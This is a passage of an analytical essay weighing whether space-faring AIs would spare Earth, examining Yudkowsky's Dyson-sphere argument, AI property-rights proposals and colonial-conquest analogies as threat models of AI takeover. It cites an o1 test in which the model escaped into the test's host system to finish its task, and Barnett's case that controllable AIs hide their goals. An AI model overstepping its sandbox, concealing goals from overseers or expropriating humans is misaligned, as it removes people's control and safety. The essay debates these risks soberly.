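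Bardi argues that people could keep the land where solar panels do poorly, much as grass survives on mountains above the height where trees can grow and shade it out. Panels do poorly under the clouds of tropical forests and monsoon regions, and beyond about 60 degrees of latitude. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people. In space near Earth, a square metre receives 1,360 watts of sunlight around the clock, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Bardi therefore expects AIs to move most of their panels into orbit, mine the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, and keep only some dry, sunny regions on Earth.

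Bardi thinks AIs would dig up whatever minerals people have not already mined, leaving a smaller human population to farm and to recycle metal from the ruins of the present civilisation. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier imagined a gentler outcome, in which robots move out into space and their human makers retire on Earth.

The treeline comparison is weak because trees cannot grow above the line at all, whereas AIs could put panels in Germany and merely get less power from them. Bardi grants this and answers that AIs short of minerals will put their panels where the sun is strongest. That answer works as long as better sites are empty. American settlers took the wetter prairie first, then moved on to the dry plains once it had filled up. So Bardi's hope depends on how long it would take AIs to fill the better sites.

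### Leaving as fast as they multiply

People hoped that space would relieve Earth long before anyone expected AIs to go there. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed huge rotating settlements made from lunar rock, and thought that emigration to them could eventually reduce Earth's population. In the 1990s the engineer Robert Zubrin applied Turner's frontier thesis to Mars. He expected Mars to help people on Earth mainly through its inventions, since settlers short of labour would have to build better machines.

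In 1959 the biologist Garrett Hardin calculated the cost of sending surplus people to planets around other stars. Even on generous assumptions, Americans would have had to cut their standard of living to 18% of its level at the time and save for a year to send away one day's growth in the world's population. Malthus had made the same objection to emigration to colonies, though the ships were much cheaper.

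AIs would be easier to move than people because they need no air or food and could build most of what they needed from material on the Moon or the asteroids. But they could also multiply much faster, and departures relieve Earth only if they keep up with growth. Suppose a million AIs live on Earth and their number doubles every year. Half of them would have to leave after each doubling to keep the number on Earth at a million. If only 40% left each year, the number on Earth would still grow by 20% a year and double in less than four years.

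An AI might be able to emigrate simply by sending its program to a computer in orbit, but the chips and power station it had been using would stay behind, and another copy could start running on them the same day. The pressure on Earth would fall only if hardware left or, more realistically, if the next factory opened in space instead of on Earth.

This second possibility makes the condition easier to meet than Hardin's example suggests. Nineteenth-century Europeans had their children in Europe, and some of those children later left. The owners of AIs would choose every year where to put new chips, and if a panel in orbit yielded ten times as much power as one in Arizona, much of the year's doubling might not happen on Earth. How much would depend on costs nobody knows yet. Bardi mentions two sources of cost. Computers in space have to get rid of waste heat without air or water, and radiation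 damages their circuits. AIs that served human customers or repaired machines on the ground would also have reasons to stay.

Space would still fill up. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and doubling a quantity 31 times multiplies it by about 2.1 billion. An AI economy that already used as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth could therefore double only about 31 times before it needed the Sun's whole output. That would take about 31 years if it doubled every year, or about 775 years if it doubled every 25 years, as Malthus assumed for people without checks on births.

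Other stars would provide enough room only for a while. No ship can travel faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of the time since departure, and a population that keeps doubling at a steady rate eventually outgrows it. If AIs kept multiplying this way, they would run out of new territory, as American farmers did, and would then have a reason to want even the poorer sites on Earth. Bardi's argument therefore supports a temporary respite for Earth better than a lasting one.

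### Seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, thinks AIs that expanded into space would not spare Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth covers about 4.54 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce the AI's energy supply by that fraction. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not give up the sunlight just because the loss was small, as Arnault would not give $77 to a stranger who asked for it just because he could easily afford to.

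Yudkowsky argues that Arnault spends $77 when he wants to, and that his wealth alone gives him no reason to spend it on any particular thing. He does not deny that Arnault gives money away. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about humans would not need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth.

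Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that can reach space still starts on Earth, where it has oceans to cool its computers and plenty of matter to turn into probes. Going elsewhere first would delay an AI with large ambitions while distant galaxies move out of its reach. Leaving a gap in the solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would also be difficult. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth would orbit faster than Earth does, so the gap would have to move through the swarm to stay in line with it. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation that would overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

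On this account, an AI that spared Earth would give up more than sunlight, and the sunlight would probably be the smaller loss. Earth contains about half the matter in the four inner planets, so an AI that wanted rock and metal would give up far more than a few parts in ten billion of its supply by leaving Earth alone. Jupiter is much bigger, but it is mostly gas and its gravity is much harder to escape.

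Delaying expansion to spare Earth could matter much more to an AI with rivals than to one without. Suppose that AI industry doubles every year and that sparing Earth sets it back by a month. Until it fills the solar system, it will always be about 6% smaller than it would have been. An AI with no competitors would reach the same limits a month later. The Sun should shine for about 5 billion more years, so the AI would lose about one part in 60 billion of its time, ignoring any galaxies that recede out of reach during the delay. An AI racing against others might lose asteroids to whoever got there first, and could not make up that loss by waiting.

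### An AI that cares a little

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that AIs might care about humans slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued this, partly because people care a little about many creatures that are of no use to them, and AIs learn a great deal from people. If he is right, slight care could be enough, because Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. An AI would leave the gap for sunlight if it valued an undisturbed Earth at more than that fraction of everything else it could do with the Sun's energy. The same fraction of a $50,000 salary is about two-thousandths of a cent.

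Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that could spare the energy to keep humans alive would not necessarily do so, just as hardly anyone feeds sugar to the nearest anthill, though people could spare it. The AI would have to prefer keeping humans alive to all of the many other uses of the same energy. They also doubt that an AI with some preference about humans would treat humans well, since it might like having them around in the way that breeders like having dogs around.

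Human treatment of wild animals is mixed evidence on whether AIs would leave Earth to humans. Governments have set aside roughly a sixth of the world's land as protected areas, at a cost far above one part in 2.2 billion of human income, so the powerful do sometimes spare room for creatures that cannot bargain for it. But much of that land is mountain, desert or ice that farmers did not want, and many species had already disappeared before anyone protected it.

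An AI that cared slightly about humans might also leave them much less than the whole Earth. Human bodies use 800 gigawatts in total, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Even if crops turned only 1% of the light that falls on them into food, feeding everyone would take about one part in 2,000. An AI that wished only for humans to survive could therefore keep them on a small part of the Earth, and give up far less than if it left the planet untouched. American officials who wanted Indians to survive but also wanted their land chose reservations for much the same reason.

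Even if most AIs cared about humans, that might not be enough to protect them if there were many AIs. Yudkowsky notes that not everyone will bend down to pick up $20 in the street, but somebody will take a billion dollars if it is free. Similarly, one AI that cared nothing for humans could take what a thousand others had left alone, unless the others were ready to stop it. The British order of 1763 that reserved land for Indians failed for lack of such enforcement.

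Yudkowsky also thinks that AI companies will select against modest AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent, and cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a computer. The target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model found a way into the system that ran the test and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. The test is good evidence that AIs will find unexpected ways to finish a task, but an AI can be persistent about a task without wanting unlimited energy after finishing it. His claim about selection is more convincing, because companies compete and customers pay for results.

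### Trading with humans

AIs that did not care about humans at all might still find them worth dealing with. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, in order to make humans safer. They imagine humans and AIs choosing whether to attack each other, and use numbers to represent how much each side ends up with.

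| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. A promise of peace would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

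Small contracts work better because an ordinary court can enforce them. Suppose each exchange, such as a new vaccine for some computing power, is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking. An attack would end these gains, so both sides prefer to keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of their calculation, but it matters more than they suggest. They write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed before peace is the better choice. This is true if the discount is small. If each side values the next exchange 0.05% less than the present one, trade overtakes an attack after about 3,600 exchanges. But if the discount is more than 0.06% per exchange, even an endless series of exchanges is worth less than 5,000, and attacking is always better. The payoffs are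 invented, so the exact threshold means little. More generally, trade protects humans only if AIs are patient or gain a good deal from each exchange, and a fast-growing AI in a race with others might be impatient and have little need for human goods.

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain what humans could sell to AIs. Hiring someone who is worse than you at a job can make sense if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of billing, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI that was better than humans at everything might likewise pay humans to look after its servers while it did something more valuable.

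Yudkowsky objects that the theory of comparative advantage assumes both traders continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of feeding them, and many were sent to glue factories. He compares this to the arrival of Europeans in America, to whom Native people's labour was not necessarily worth more than the land those people lived on.

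Salib and Goldstein agree that the argument can fail in this way if AIs are short of energy. Humans would then compete with AIs for energy, and the AIs would gain by taking over the world's power supply and letting humans starve. If AIs are instead short of chips, humans make good employees because they do not consume chips.

Expansion into space could make AIs either more or less likely to trade with humans. Plentiful sunlight in orbit would favour trade by making AIs less likely to run short of energy, at least until they were using all of the Sun's output. But servers in space would be out of reach of the human technicians who might have maintained them on Earth. AIs in space might still buy inventions or entertainment from Earth, or the organic compounds that Bardi thinks living cells could supply, but it is hard to say how much these would be worth to them.

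Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves, because they fear that AIs could soon outnumber humans many times over and act together with their own copies. So their proposal for peace partly depends on preventing the growth that would push AIs into space. Some defenders of AI rights reply that crowding would limit itself, because land and power would become more expensive, making each extra AI less profitable. But whoever makes a new AI keeps its earnings and shares the cost of the crowding with everyone else.

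### Letting AIs go free

Matthew Barnett, in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, defends similar rights mainly as a way to reduce deception. He expects AIs with their own goals to appear before any of them could overpower humanity. An AI that people can shut down or retrain at will has a strong reason to hide its goals, but if the law lets it earn money and spend it freely, it can pursue them openly. Barnett's example is an AI that wants only to make paper clips. If it stole, it might lose its freedom or be switched off, so it would get more paper clips by taking a job and buying them.

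One commenter compared this to ending burglary by handing burglars the money. Whatever the law forbids, the commenter argued, some AIs will gain by secretly doing it. AIs don't catch diseases, so an AI that expected to double its wealth in a pandemic might release a virus even with a 40% chance of getting caught. Most people never seriously consider such plans because they badly want to fit in with those around them, and AIs may lack that wish.

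Barnett replied that conflict comes from particular incentives and failed bargains, not simply from different goals, and that a good legal system would give most AIs no reason to harm anyone. Both sides may be right about different periods. Barnett's paper-clip maker behaves well because it is about as capable as a person and fears punishment. By the time AIs could put a large industry into orbit, human police would have trouble punishing them, and any deterrent would have to come from other AIs.

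### Frightening the other AIs

In *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have reason to leave humans' property alone even if humans sold nothing and lived entirely on rents and dividends. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

He asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could change the law, and they would win a war. He thinks the main reason is fear of what would follow. Once a majority had stripped one group of everything, no other group would feel safe, and people would work and invest less. He cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories and, by his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A world war and a civil war caused some of that collapse, so these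 figures overstate the effect of seizing property alone.

However, Alaskans still work. On the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AIs could take the property of those who produce nothing and leave every working AI secure. Assadi answered that newer AIs will eventually make each generation of AIs obsolete, and the older ones will then live on their savings, so they would not want a rule that lets those who are useful take property from those who are not. Filan thought engineers might keep upgrading the older AIs so that they never became obsolete, and Assadi wondered why they could not upgrade humans too.

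Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI races far ahead of everyone else, because such an AI would have nobody to frighten. He puts the chance of such a sudden takeoff, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software, at 5% to 10%. His argument would also fail if AIs could cooperate so perfectly that they no longer needed property rules. He doubts they could, because AIs cannot fully read their own networks or one another's, and either side could hide a flaw in any machine they built together to enforce a deal. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they don't.

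So he needs many AIs of differing abilities, and that is the situation in which an individual AI could lose the most by sparing Earth, because it would be racing against the others. Having more AIs also makes it more likely that one will start taking from humans. Filan suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that after the first theft the rest would have less reason to hold back. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one AI would do it is about 39% with 100 AIs and more than 99% with 1,000. Assadi agreed that this was worrying, and hoped that the AIs would police one another.

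Expropriating one group has frightened others in some historical cases but not in all. Salib and Goldstein mention Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent these men money could no longer collect it, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The damage spread much as Assadi's argument predicts, because credit linked the victims and the onlookers.

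Assadi thinks that breaking treaties with the Cherokee and removing them was a mistake even from the American government's selfish point of view, because tribes further west learned not to trust it and fought harder. Distrust did make some wars longer and more expensive. But western nations, including the Lakota, went on signing treaties for decades after removal, and the United States got the land. Removal also didn't make Georgians' own deeds less secure, since the law kept those separate from Indian title.

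Space could divide property in the same way. Assadi writes that expropriation is more likely when a powerful and sharply separate society suddenly meets a weaker one, and that shared institutions protect the weaker side. AIs that grew up inside human companies and courts would share those institutions with humans. But AIs that had spent several decades among the asteroids, under their own rules and with few dealings with humans, might not see a land title in Kent as the same kind of thing as a claim to a crater on Ceres. If they came back to take Earth's metals, the AIs still under Earth's law might be alarmed, but those in space would have less to fear from the precedent. So the property argument looks strongest for AIs that never leave.

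### Conquistadors, rajahs and Tasmanians

Writers on AI have used colonial conquests as precedents for some years. On the AXRP podcast, Filan cited an argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, that technologically advanced societies have sometimes killed the people of less advanced ones and taken their property. Kokotajlo's best-known example is the conquistadors. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with a small force of Spaniards and many local allies who hated Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor, whose country was just emerging from a civil war and had probably already suffered from European diseases. Others add the British in Australia and the Portuguese, whose better ships and cannon let their small, poor kingdom dominate trading ports around the Indian Ocean.

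These cases show that a small group with better tools and lucky timing can take control of a much larger society, but they are weaker evidence about what happens next. Assadi points out that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala, which had helped Cortés, kept some of its lands. The rulers of Hyderabad kept theirs throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left. Assadi also tells a story that the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing the Chinese would pay better.

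The objection is right about these places, but in all of them the conquerors were few and lived off the people they ruled. The Mongols spared Chinese farmers because the farmers paid taxes. In Georgia and the Waikato, the newcomers wanted the land and could work it themselves, and the earlier owners lost nearly all of it. AIs that could do every job would have no need for human taxpayers, just as Georgia's settlers had no need for Cherokee ones.

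Assadi considers Tasmania the nearest thing to a rational total expropriation. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost some of its tools and skills. British settlers began arriving in 1803. Within a few decades they had killed many Tasmanians, and the government had moved most of the survivors to a settlement on a smaller island, where the majority died. Assadi gives two reasons why the case of AIs and humans would differ. First, the gap in abilities between the British and the Tasmanians was enormous from the first day, whereas AIs are overtaking humans gradually, one skill at a time. Second, the British and the Tasmanians had never shared a system of property, and the Tasmanians had no government with which the British could negotiate.

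Assadi overstates the last point. In the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled around the island and persuaded the remaining groups to surrender, so the British did find people to negotiate with. His other points are stronger, though the first protects humans only while the gap stays small. Assadi accepts that the gap will eventually be as wide as it was in Tasmania, but he hopes that by then AIs and humans will have shared the same courts and markets for generations.

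Even then, Assadi does not promise that humans would keep what they have. He expects AIs to end up owning most property in any case, because they will earn more and invest it, and he expects wars and revolutions to continue. Of the American policies toward Indians, he singles out Thomas Jefferson's as economically rational, though not just. In his account, Jefferson wanted Indians to take up modern farming so they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land and sell the rest to the United States, under some pressure. Assadi thinks everyone might have gained from this, and it would certainly have been better than removal. But an AI that dealt with humans as Jefferson meant to deal with the Cherokee would leave them about a tenth of the Earth.
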